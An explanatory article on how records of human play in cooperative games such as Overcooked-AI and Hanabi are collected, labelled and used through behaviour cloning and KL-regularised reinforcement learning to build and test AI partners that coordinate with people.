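# Human gameplay data for training and evaluating collaborative AI agents

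## Why would an AI partner need to learn from how people play?

Human gameplay data are records of the moves people made in a game and, in some collections, the messages they exchanged or their own account of what they were thinking. Researchers gather these records from cooperative games, in which all players share one score, and use them to build AI agents that can work with people. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The games stand in for settings such as robotics and driving, where the outcome of a program's action also depends on what a nearby person does next.

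Collecting records of human play is slow and expensive, and some of the most famous game-playing programs never used any. The case for human data therefore starts with how those programs learn and why their method has problems in a team.

A player's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Formally, it gives the probability π(a | h) that the player takes action a after the history h of everything it has seen and done so far. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one game. Most of the agents discussed here learn their policies through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to higher scores become more probable. This takes an enormous number of games, and the easiest co-player to provide is a copy of the agent. Researchers call training with a copy *self-play*, and they use the same term for scoring an agent together with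 its copy.

Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, has worked very well in competitive games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves, knew only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and studied no human games. After four hours of training it outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the finished version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. Such a program also copes with human opponents, even though they play differently from its copies. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) proposed that this is because the games are competitive.

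### A mistake by an opponent and a mistake by a partner

Carroll and colleagues used two small games to illustrate why an AI partner needs to learn from how people play. In each game, the agent chooses left or right, then the person chooses left or right, and the game ends with a payoff.

The competitive game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever the agent gains, the person loses. The agent therefore plans for the reply that hurts it most. It rejects left, where the person has a damaging reply, and goes right, where the person's best reply (left) still leaves the agent with 3. If the person mistakenly replies right, the agent gets 7 instead.

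In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because it assumes that its partner will choose what is best for both of them, which would be to reply right for a payoff of 8. The person replies left instead, and both receive 1, the worst payoff in the game.

These results follow from how each agent chooses its move. Let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff when the agent plays a and the person replies b. The competitive agent picks the move with the best worst case, the maximum over a of the minimum over b of u(a, b), which is 3. This forecast is the least the agent can get from that move, so a human error can only raise the payoff or leave it unchanged. The cooperative agent picks the move that leads to the best joint result, the maximum of u(a, b) over both a and b, which is 8. No reply can improve on that forecast, so a surprise from the partner can only lower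 the payoff or leave it unchanged.

Self-play makes a cooperative agent too optimistic about its partner. The agent trains with a copy of itself that shares its plan and reliably carries out the other half, so training never penalises a plan that fails when the partner doesn't do its part.

The same contrast holds for full-sized games. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain it in *The Hanabi Challenge* using equilibria, which are sets of policies where no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can take its part from any equilibrium without loss, whichever equilibrium the opponent chooses its part from, so finding one equilibrium guarantees a worst-case result. A program such as AlphaZero only approximates an equilibrium, but evidently closely enough to beat strong opponents it has never seen. Teamwork offers no such guarantee. For example, everyone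 driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has perfectly mastered one is dangerous among drivers who follow the other.

A cooperative agent that plans for the worst assumes its partner will sabotage it, so it passes up the 8 even with a partner who was about to provide it. To choose better, the agent needs an estimate of what the person will do. If the person replies right with probability p, then going left is worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p. If the agent also had a safe move worth, say, 5, going left would be better only if p were above 4/7. The rules of the game do not determine p, but the agent can estimate it from records of people facing the same choice, and this is the basic argument for collecting them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) state in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that, given accurate predictions of human behaviour,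 the whole problem would reduce to learning a *best response*, the policy that scores highest with a given partner.

However, agents trained without human partners have done well in mixed human-AI teams in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these agents may have carried their teams through individual skill, in which case their success would be little evidence that they can coordinate. To separate skill from coordination, researchers need games in which a highly skilled player who doesn't coordinate does poorly, or at least scores far fewer points than a coordinated team could. Most of the evidence on human gameplay data comes from two such games.

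### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points. At every timestep, each cook chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on the tile in front of the cook. Onions and dishes never run out. In the original experiments, a scored game lasts 400 timesteps, so the score depends on how quickly the cooks work and how they divide the labour.

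The game has five kitchens, each with its own difficulty. Cramped Room is small enough that the cooks bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to some tasks than others, and the team does best when each takes the tasks that suit their side. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel between opposite corners without blocking the corridor. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions all the way round, but passing them across a central counter is faster.

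One situation in Asymmetric Advantages reproduces the cooperative payoff game. A soup is ready, a second pot still needs an onion, and the person is standing near the soup and the dishes. The best plan is for the person, who is well placed to fill pots, to add the onion while the agent, who is well placed to serve, delivers the soup. But the person has seen the finished soup and is heading for a dish. An agent that assumes an optimal partner will expect the person to turn round and fetch the onion, so it will keep walking towards its own dish dispenser. Both cooks then go for the same soup, and neither adds the onion to the second pot.

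*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that coordination accounts for less of the difficulty in Overcooked-AI than people had assumed. Gessler and colleagues added situations that an unknown partner might create to an agent's training, and concluded that most failures with strangers occurred because the agent had not encountered those game states before and had not learned what to do in them. This is a case of *distribution shift*, the mismatch that arises when a model meets situations unlike those in its training data. They consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and designed a harder successor. A low score with a new partner in Overcooked-AI may therefore reflect unfamiliar positions more than misread intentions, which are central to Hanabi.

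### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, in which everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it ("your first and third cards are red"). This uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. A played card joins its stack if it comes next in order. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. If the team loses all three lives, its official score is zero, although some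 studies count the cards already played.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is not enough to tell players both the colour and the number of every card they need to play. Good players make up for this by considering why a teammate chose a particular hint. Suppose that early in the game a teammate points to your only red card. The hint's literal meaning is just that the card is red. But giving it used up a token, and a teammate is unlikely to use one on a useless card, so it is probably the red 1 and you should play it. Beginners reason this way in their first game, according to Bard and colleagues.

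Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Ana tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. Carl will assume it is playable, but Ben can see that it is the red 2 and that the red 1 is not yet on the table. Ben trusts that Ana would not set Carl up to fail, so he concludes that he must be holding the red 1 himself, most likely as his newest card. He plays it, which makes Carl's 2 playable, so one token gets two cards played.

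A *convention* is a shared rule for reading meaning into an action beyond its literal content. Agents trained by self-play discover conventions too, and some of them are very strange. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) describes an agent that averaged 23.9 points out of 25 when playing with its own copy. When one copy hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card more than 80 per cent of the time, though the hint might literally have pointed to quite different cards. This code is efficient because a player usually knows least about the card it has just drawn. Conventions of all kinds carried roughly 40 per cent of the information that passed between the copies. But a person who hears "your second card is red" will look at the second card, and would not guess that the hint means "play your newest card".

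### Partners who never practised together

The more basic problem with the red-and-yellow code is that it is arbitrary. Swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so the rules give no reason to use red rather than blue as the signal. Human players could in principle learn the code, but a second training run may produce a different one.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself to maximise their score will always settle on one of the nine, and earns 1 point with that copy. When it plays with an agent from a separate training run, the two match only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. Two sensible strangers would both pull the 0.9 lever, because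 it is the only one that stands out.

*Cross-play* measures this kind of failure by scoring agents with partners they did not train with. Let J(A, B) be the average score when policy A takes the first seat and policy B the second. The self-play score of A is J(A, A), and the cross-play score of A and B is the average of J(A, B) and J(B, A), so that seat order doesn't affect the result. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by one method, with different random starting points and neural network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

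*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. Hu and colleagues used the term narrowly, for partners whose designers had all prepared them to play with strangers. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) likewise reserves it for partners trained with the same algorithm, and calls the general case, which includes people, ad-hoc teamplay. Many researchers use "zero-shot coordination" for both. High cross-play between agents trained with the same algorithm is only a first step, since agents that coordinate well with one another may still baffle a person.

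Self-play does not always produce private codes. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on large language models, which write their policies as code, coordinate well with independently built partners after testing their drafts only in self-play. Other training methods also discourage arbitrary codes without human data. But human conventions can be arbitrary too. Players on the website hanab.live follow a published set called the H-group conventions, and an agent could not work out the full set from the rules of Hanabi. It would have to be told the conventions or learn them from games in which people used them.

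### Two uses for the records

Records of human play can be used to train agents. Each trajectory shows which actions people took in which situations, so a program can learn to imitate them, and an agent can then practise with that program instead of a copy of itself. Researchers can also use the records to test agents. They can build a *human proxy*, a program trained on human play that stands in for a person as a test partner, or they can hold some games out of training and check how well an agent predicts the moves in them.

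Training and testing need separate games, because an agent will look better than it is if it is tested with a partner it has practised with. Carroll and colleagues divided their recorded games into two sets, one for the agent's practice partner and one for the proxy that tested it. Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 Hanabi games for training, but withheld from developers the rest of their much larger collection and the proxies they built from it. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people who were copying a route from one map to another to explain each action. A model can train on the players' stated reasons as well as their moves, and researchers can test its predictions of both.

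## What do records of cooperative play contain?

The simplest record of a cooperative game is its trajectory, which for two players consists of the state s_t at each step t and the actions a_t¹ and a_t² that they chose. Some collections also include what the players said, what they saw and pressed, or what their bodies were doing, and many include labels added afterwards.

Take an invented moment from a kitchen game like Overcooked-AI, but with voice chat. Two soups are ready, and Ana picks up a dish.

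| Layer | Invented entry | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| State | Step 212. Both pots hold finished soup. Ana has empty hands and faces the dishes. Ben is carrying an onion. | The situation in which each player had to choose |
| Actions | Ana: interact. Ben: stay. | What they chose. A program could already learn from this that people fetch a dish when soup is ready. |
| Speech | Ben, half a second earlier: "Can you get that one?" | A likely reason: Ben asked her to |
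| Video and input devices | Ana tapped the left key for 90 milliseconds, then pressed "interact". | A hesitation: she had started to go somewhere else |
| Bodily signals | Ana's gaze rested on the right-hand pot for 0.6 seconds. | Which soup she took "that one" to mean |
| Labels | Ben's remark: request. Ana's skill: beginner. | An interpretation that other researchers can search and count |

Each layer helps explain why Ana picked up the dish, but the later ones cost more to collect. Logging states and actions costs very little once people are playing, whereas recording gaze requires an eye tracker for every player. Players' own explanations of their moves, like those in *Humans' ALMANAC*, are another kind of label.

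### Actions and speech

A game engine, the software that runs a game, already tracks the game's state, so researchers only have to save it. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded pairs of strangers playing Portal 2, a puzzle game in which players shoot linked doorways onto walls, step into one and come out of the other. The engine's files give each player's position and direction of view 60 times a second, so researchers can replay a whole game, even from an angle that neither player had. The team also recorded each player's screen, which matters because people can only react to what they can see.

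The Portal Dialogue Corpus covers 18 pairs, 11 hours 25 minutes of play and about 24,500 utterances, averaging 4.4 words each. Only 3 per cent of the utterances were small talk. When the speaker changed after a pause, the median pause was 666 milliseconds, compared with 380 in a corpus of ordinary conversation. This is consistent with players being busy in the game between remarks. Those pauses are blank in a transcript, but a researcher with the game log can see what the players were doing, such as lining up a portal.

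Overcooked-AI has no channel for talking. *Task Proficiency-Aware Dialogue Analysis in a Real-Time Cooking Game Environment* (Nakae and Inaba, 2025) observes that the game is so easy that players' conversation can become monotonous when they do talk. The study instead used a harder cooking game with chopping, two cooking methods and orders that expire. Its corpus contains 3,412 utterances and 48,781 actions (excluding waits) from 54 players in 111 pairs.

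The number of recorded steps is a poor guide to how many decisions a dataset contains. Each of the 111 cooking games lasts 100 seconds and accepts one action per player in each of 40 frames a second, which gives the two players 8,000 chances to act per game. Across all the games, players used about 5.5 per cent of these chances. A program that always predicted "wait" would therefore be right about 19 times in 20 without using any information about the game.

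### Screens, keyboards and brains

For *PLAICraft*, He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing on their Minecraft server. Players gather materials, build things and can talk to anyone whose character is nearby. The current release holds 5,525 hours from 232 players in five streams: the screen, the sound the player heard, the player's microphone, mouse movements and key presses. Timestamps accurate to the millisecond align the streams.

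These streams don't label the actions. PLAICraft records a mouse button press and release where an Overcooked-AI log records "interact", so a model has to work out from the video that this broke a block. But the same format suits almost any program with a screen and a keyboard, and He and colleagues propose extending their platform to web browsers and office software. PLAICraft also has no score. All its players share one world, which has run for two years without a reset, so researchers have to judge from what two people built and said whether they cooperated well.

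*The ToMCAT Dataset* (Pyarelal, Duong and colleagues, 2023) describes data from forty teams of three who carried out search-and-rescue missions in Minecraft while wearing caps that took two kinds of brain measurement. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity at the scalp within milliseconds, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track slower changes in blood oxygen. Other sensors recorded gaze, heartbeat and the skin's electrical conductance. The database has about 980 million rows, including 7 million rows of raw EEG from a single cooperative ping-pong task.

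It is not yet clear how much of this would help an AI partner. Pyarelal and colleagues trained neural networks to predict from brain signals how pleasant people had rated a picture on a five-point scale. The EEG network was right 29.3 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 27.5 per cent. The fNIRS networks were right between 26.8 and 30.4 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 29.0 per cent. Most of the training data came from people other than the one whose rating the network had to predict, and the same sensor sits over slightly different brain regions in different people.

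Pyarelal and colleagues also checked whether teams scored higher when their members' brain signals rose and fell together. For one fNIRS channel at the forehead, this synchrony accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in scores in the first rescue mission and 2 per cent in the second. With so many channels, a few will match the scores by chance. Pyarelal and colleagues suspect that some of their results are spurious, and they present both experiments as exploratory.

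### Labels and agreement between annotators

A dialogue act is the job an utterance does in a conversation, such as informing, requesting or apologising. Labelling these acts lets researchers count them in free conversation. Nakae and Inaba found that pairs who more often informed, agreed with and thanked each other had higher scores. Such findings are only as reliable as the labels. Somebody who shouts "Lettuce!" in a busy kitchen may be asking for it or announcing it, and no measurement can settle which, but researchers can check whether separate annotators choose the same label.

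The plain percentage of matching labels is misleading, because annotators who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose two annotators each label 80 per cent of utterances "inform" and 20 per cent "request". They would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of utterances. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

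Four annotators labelled 176 utterances from the Portal corpus in five ways. Working from the transcript, they reached an average kappa of 0.72 for the grammatical form of an utterance, 0.58 for its function in the joint task and 0.39 for how certain the speaker was. Access to the sound and video made almost no difference to their agreement. Tomlin and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the whole corpus. On all five types of label, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with one another. Its kappa for function was only 0.28, so its function labels are a poor substitute for human ones in training a model.

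Nakae and Inaba also used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label every utterance five times, and kept the majority label. The five runs agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two annotators), but a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. When a person labelled 201 of the utterances, kappa between the person and the model was 0.604, compared with 0.80 between annotators of an older corpus of telephone conversations. Nakae and Inaba attribute the gap partly to one-word remarks like "Lettuce".

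### The same record in a real kitchen

Outside games, researchers have to reconstruct the state themselves. *CoMind* (Gavryushin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 125 people cooking in pairs in 55 real kitchens, over 80 sessions and about 41 hours. Both cooks wore glasses that recorded their view and tracked their gaze and hands. Two more cameras filmed from the front and back, and the researchers made 3D scans of each kitchen and of the pots and pans. The recordings still didn't identify actions as a game log does, so annotators marked by hand which object both cooks were attending to, who was about to pass what to whom, and whether a word or gesture had prompted it. A member of the research team reviewed all the labels.

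Models can learn from these labels. In one test, models predicted what the helper in a pair would do next from a few video frames and ten seconds of transcribed speech. Qwen3-VL 32B, an open-weight model that handles images and text, chose the right verb 14 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common verb would have scored 34 per cent. After training on CoMind, the model reached 65 per cent on people who were not in the training set. Some of that gain may come from learning which of the dataset's 22 verbs the annotators favoured, since its accuracy at naming the object rose much less, from 35 to 43 per cent.

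### Laboratories, paid crowds and open servers

In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same equipment, seat players apart and deal with faults as they happen. The main costs are staff, rooms and sensors, while paying the players is fairly cheap. ToMCAT participants received a $10 gift card for each hour or course credit, according to the form they signed, the University of Arizona's *Consent to Participate in Research* (2023). The usual three and a half hours therefore cost $105 in gift cards for a team of three.

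Laboratory studies exclude people who can't reach the laboratory or don't meet the eligibility rules. ToMCAT's participants had to be adults who read and spoke English and had no major physical limitation that would interfere with using a computer. CoMind did not use a laboratory but still needed people on site, and its cooks were aged 18 to 38, mostly in their early to mid-twenties.

Researchers can collect gameplay data from paid players at home. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) released CoGrid, a tool for building grid-based games, and the Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG), which runs games in a web browser and matches up players. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.50 for about 15 minutes. This works out at $6 to $12 an hour, close to ToMCAT's rate, so any saving comes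 from not needing a laboratory.

The drawback is that nobody is watching the players. In a replica of one Overcooked-AI kitchen, McDonald and Gonzalez excluded people who did nothing in at least 97.5 per cent of steps or left the web page for 90 per cent of a game. This removed 2 of the 20 human pairs and 6 of the 29 people who played with an AI agent. A stricter limit on inactivity might have excluded attentive players, since the cooking-game counts suggest that they also spend most frames waiting.

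If every key press has to travel to a server before the game can move on, a player with a slow connection can barely take part. MUG can instead run a copy of the game in each browser and predict the distant partner's next action, usually by repeating the last one. If the prediction is wrong, MUG rewinds and corrects the game. By then, the player may have spent a few frames reacting to a move that the partner never made and that a corrected log doesn't contain. Researchers can also screen people by connection speed or device type, which leaves the rejected people out of the data. MUG has no chat either, so its records lack the speech layer.

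*CrowdPlay* describes an earlier platform of this sort, which Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes built to collect human play of Atari games. The Farama Foundation's *The CrowdPlay Atari Dataset* reports over 300 hours of collected play, and its *CrowdPlay Usage Scenarios* mentions a custom cooperative version of Space Invaders. McDonald and Gonzalez report that nobody has maintained the platform since 2025.

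Public game sites accumulate logs because people enjoy playing there. Hanab.live is the main example for Hanabi, and PLAICraft's open server works similarly. He et al. considered hiring players too expensive to be practical, so they offered free Minecraft and advertised it through posters, Google, YouTube and TikTok, which drew more than 18,000 people. The team still had to provide each player with a cloud computer for each session, and moderators watched the server round the clock. Anyone could join, but the server attracted Minecraft enthusiasts, and the game lagged for people who lived far from the data centres. The released speech data also leaves out what players said in languages other than English.

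Even these volunteers had an incentive to socialise. A language model rated their conversations as they played, and players who socialised more earned extra time to play alone. This reward may have prompted some of the talk.

### What spoils the data

Some of the moves in a log may not come from a person. In CrowdPlay, an AI agent can take over when a player disconnects, so the log marks every step with 1 for a human and 2 for an AI, as Farama Foundation's *Using the CrowdPlay Dataset Engine* explains. Anyone who ignores this mark will base a model of human play partly on an AI's moves. Similarly, in 147 of 1,014 cases in ToMCAT, an experimenter replaced a participant who didn't turn up or dropped out, and experimenters know the task too well for their play to represent a newcomer's.

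Written material is easier to fake than play, since a player paid to explain each move could easily paste in an answer from a chatbot. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) warns that widespread use of language models threatens the quality of data from paid platforms. It argues that filtering out AI text is not enough, and that collectors should rely more on people's own interest in the task.

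A small group of people can also supply much of the play. The median PLAICraft player recorded one session of about four minutes, and 85 per cent played for less than half an hour in total. The PLAICraft release includes only people who played for at least five hours. They make up 1.3 per cent of the players but account for about 42 per cent of all the hours, an average of nearly 24 hours each. A model trained on their recordings will learn how keen players behave once they know the game, but will have few examples of the confused first minutes, which were all that most visitors recorded. If one person's games are in both the training set and the test set, a model can also score well just by learning that person's habits. The CoMind team avoided this by putting different people in each set.

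Unfinished games cause problems whether researchers keep or discard them. Tomlin and colleagues stopped every Portal session after an hour, by which time 12 of the 18 pairs had reached the second set of levels, so all the recordings of those levels come from the faster pairs. Discarding unfinished games would make things worse because it would remove many examples of teamwork breaking down, and an AI partner needs those examples.

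Selecting games by score narrows the range of skill in a similar way. The sample code in CrowdPlay's documentation trains on Space Invaders games that scored at least 50 points, which is sensible for building a strong player but not a partner that has to play with beginners. Nakae and Inaba made sure to include both strong players and beginners. They first gave every player a 100-second solo test, in which nine people scored below zero and some scored above 100. In 40 of the 111 pairs, the partners' scores differed by more than 85 points.

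Technical faults also spoil some recordings. Nakae and Inaba lost some games to faulty microphones. In PLAICraft, the remote-desktop software sometimes logged the pointer's on-screen position as a movement, which swung the player's camera around, usually until it pointed straight down. This affected 0.79 per cent of play, according to He and colleagues. A model trained on those stretches would learn that players occasionally look straight down for no reason.

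Consent and privacy limit what other researchers can use. ToMCAT's participants agreed that video showing their faces could go to other research teams and that the university would keep their data forever. They could later withdraw only the audio. The Portal team's agreement with its ethics board keeps audio out of the public release, so most users get transcripts and silent video with subtitles, and must request access to hear the players' tone of voice. PLAICraft does release players' speech. He et al. removed identifying details but warn that full anonymity is difficult with audio, and since they accepted consent from guardians, some of the voices may be children's.

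## How is a game log turned into a model of a human player?

A model of a human player is a policy learned from records of people's play. Researchers usually train it by *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the action a person took from what that person had observed. The resulting model, or clone, can predict people's next moves fairly well and still play badly, so researchers often add a second stage of training to improve its play.

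### Behaviour cloning

Researchers first split each recorded game into one sequence of decisions per player. Each decision becomes an example, with the player's observations as the input and the action the player chose as the correct answer. In Overcooked-AI, the input can be the current state of the kitchen, because both cooks can see all of it. In Hanabi, the input has to include the history of the game, since an old hint may still matter, and has to leave out the player's own cards.

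A neural network converts the input into a probability for each action. Since there is a fixed list of actions (six in Overcooked-AI), this is ordinary classification, the same kind of task as labelling photographs "cat", "dog" or "horse". Training minimises the standard loss for classification, the *cross-entropy*:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log π(a_t | h_t)

Here N is the number of examples, h_t is what the player had observed by step t, and a_t is the action the player took. An example adds 0.36 to the sum if the network gave that action a probability of 0.7, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often people chose each action. If 70 per cent of players fetch a dish in some situation and 30 per cent fetch an onion, the ideal clone gives those actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The loss does not depend on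 the game score, so a clone learns people's mistakes along with their good moves.

In a game, a clone can draw its action at random from these probabilities or always take the most likely one, which filters out occasional blunders. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website BoardGameArena. The clone matched the person's move 63.6 per cent of the time. When it always took its most likely move and played with a copy of itself, it averaged 19.7 points, compared with 15.9 in the human games.

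Clones of strong players tend to play worse than the players they imitate. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess clones that each imitate players of a particular rating. The clone trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, except in very fast games, where people have little time to think. A likely reason is that strong players look several moves ahead, whereas a clone chooses a move directly from the position.

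### Errors that build on each other

A clone learns only from situations that people reached. When it plays, its own actions help determine what it faces next, so it can cause its own distribution shift. One mistake can take it into a position that the records barely cover, where its next prediction is little better than a guess and another mistake is more likely.

Suppose a clone has a 0.99 probability of staying in familiar states at each step and never returns to them after leaving. Its chance of staying in familiar states for a whole 400-step game of Overcooked-AI is then 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. For an even chance, its probability of leaving at each step would have to be only about 1 in 580.

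The assumption that the clone never recovers from a mistake is too harsh for a kitchen, where a cook who takes a wrong turn can usually walk back. Hanabi games are much shorter, at about 66 turns for two players, and the same clone would get through roughly half of them. But the team can't regain a lost life, and losing the third reduces the score to zero.

Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 human games per kitchen in Overcooked-AI, so they gave their clones a hand-designed summary of the state that made learning easier. Even so, the clones sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other. People probably step aside after a collision or two, so the records would contain few long stand-offs to learn from. Carroll and colleagues got stuck clones moving again by adding a rule that made them take a random action, but this rule was not learned from human play.

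### Reinforcement learning held close to the clone

Reinforcement learning offers a more general repair. The clone plays a great many games, including ones that go wrong in ways the records don't cover, and learns from the score which actions help. The danger is that ordinary self-play will replace its human conventions with private ones. Researchers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original clone. Dizdarević and colleagues used this loss to build the human proxies for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2):

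(1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · KL(clone‖policy)

The policy starts as an exact copy of the clone, and training then adjusts it to make the total as small as possible. The first term, L_RL, is the reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the policy towards actions that earn more points. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the clone's:

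KL(clone‖policy) = Σ_a clone(a | h) · log [clone(a | h) / policy(a | h)]

The divergence is zero when the policy and the clone agree exactly. Suppose the clone assigns probabilities of 0.6 to giving a hint, 0.3 to playing a card and 0.1 to discarding. A policy that shifts these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.02. One that nearly always discards, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.9, has a divergence of 2.2.

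The weight λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, and the training is plain self-play that happens to start from human play. At λ = 1 the score disappears, and the policy does best by remaining the clone, mistakes included. Dizdarević and colleagues tried eight values from 0 to 0.7 on a two-player Hanabi clone that correctly predicted 67 per cent of people's moves in games held out for testing. Six of them show the pattern:

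| λ | Games scoring zero (of 5,000) | Perfect games (of 5,000) | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 143 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 247 | 43% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 1,351 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1,821 | 63% |
| 0.50 | 21 | 1,280 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 113 | 1,166 | 67% |

Without the penalty, the policy played reliably but no longer resembled a person. It never scored zero when paired with a copy of itself, but it predicted only a third of people's moves and played poorly with the original clone. With a very strong penalty, it remained human-like but still made some of the clone's fatal mistakes. A penalty of around 0.2 eliminated those mistakes and lowered prediction accuracy by about four percentage points.

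### Where the method came from

Much of the earlier work used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's help to gain it. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to imitate players from more than 150,000 human games, then used it as the starting point for self-play. Both versions beat the popular rule-based programs, but Jacob and colleagues report that cooperation broke down in the self-play version, even though it had started from human play.

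Jacob and colleagues added the penalty to search, in which a program works out the likely results of its options before each move. For Hanabi, their rule gives each action a probability proportional to

clone(a | h) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the number of points the search expects to follow from action a. In this version λ can be any positive number. Suppose the clone gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1, and λ is 1. If B is worth half a point more, the program still chooses A about 85 per cent of the time. If B is worth five points more, perhaps because A would lose the team's last life, it chooses B about 94 per cent of the time. Human habit decides between moves of similar value, and the score takes over when the habitual move would be a disaster.

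This rule measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the policy to the clone, but Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form made little difference. In Diplomacy, one setting predicted people's orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. In chess, search raised the accuracy of the strongest Maia model from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, and in Go it raised the accuracy of a clone of professional players from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. These small gains show that making a clone stronger can also make it a better model of people who plan.

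*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the penalty to self-play. Agents trained without it drifted further from human play as training went on, even when they started from a clone. An agent trained with it became much stronger and still predicted people's moves well. AlphaStar, an earlier program for the video game StarCraft II, used a similar penalty, but mainly to help it explore different strategies.

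For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used several values of λ to imitate different levels of skill. They generated 250,000 new games with penalised search, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and trained a second clone on those games with λ as an extra input. When paired with a copy of itself, this clone averaged between 21.8 points at the strongest penalty and 22.7 at the weakest, compared with 19.7 for the original clone. They also used the penalty when training an agent to play with such models.

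### The hanab.live proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players were good, averaging 23.1 and 22.9 out of 25. The researchers set aside 858 two-player and 221 three-player games for the final test, and the same numbers for checks during development.

Their clones are recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the game from turn to turn. This memory lets a clone adjust when a partner does something unexpected, even though its weights stay fixed after training. During training, the team randomly swapped the five colours to make the same games more varied. After each pass through the data, every clone played 5,000 games with copies of itself, and the team kept the version with the highest average score. They tried many network designs and chose the best two for each number of players.

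The four chosen clones then trained through self-play with the penalty, using λ values from 0.1 to 0.3, for five billion steps each. This produced the four human proxies.

| | Two-player clones | Two-player proxies | Three-player clones | Three-player proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with own copies | 19 to 20 | 22.6 to 23.0 | 5 to 7 | 20.9 to 21.2 |
| Games scoring zero | 11 to 18% | 0.1% or less | 66 to 76% | 0.2 to 0.3% |
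| Perfect games | 16 to 20% | 24 to 30% | 1 to 2% | 3 to 4% |
| Human moves predicted | 67% | 63% | 51% | 44% |

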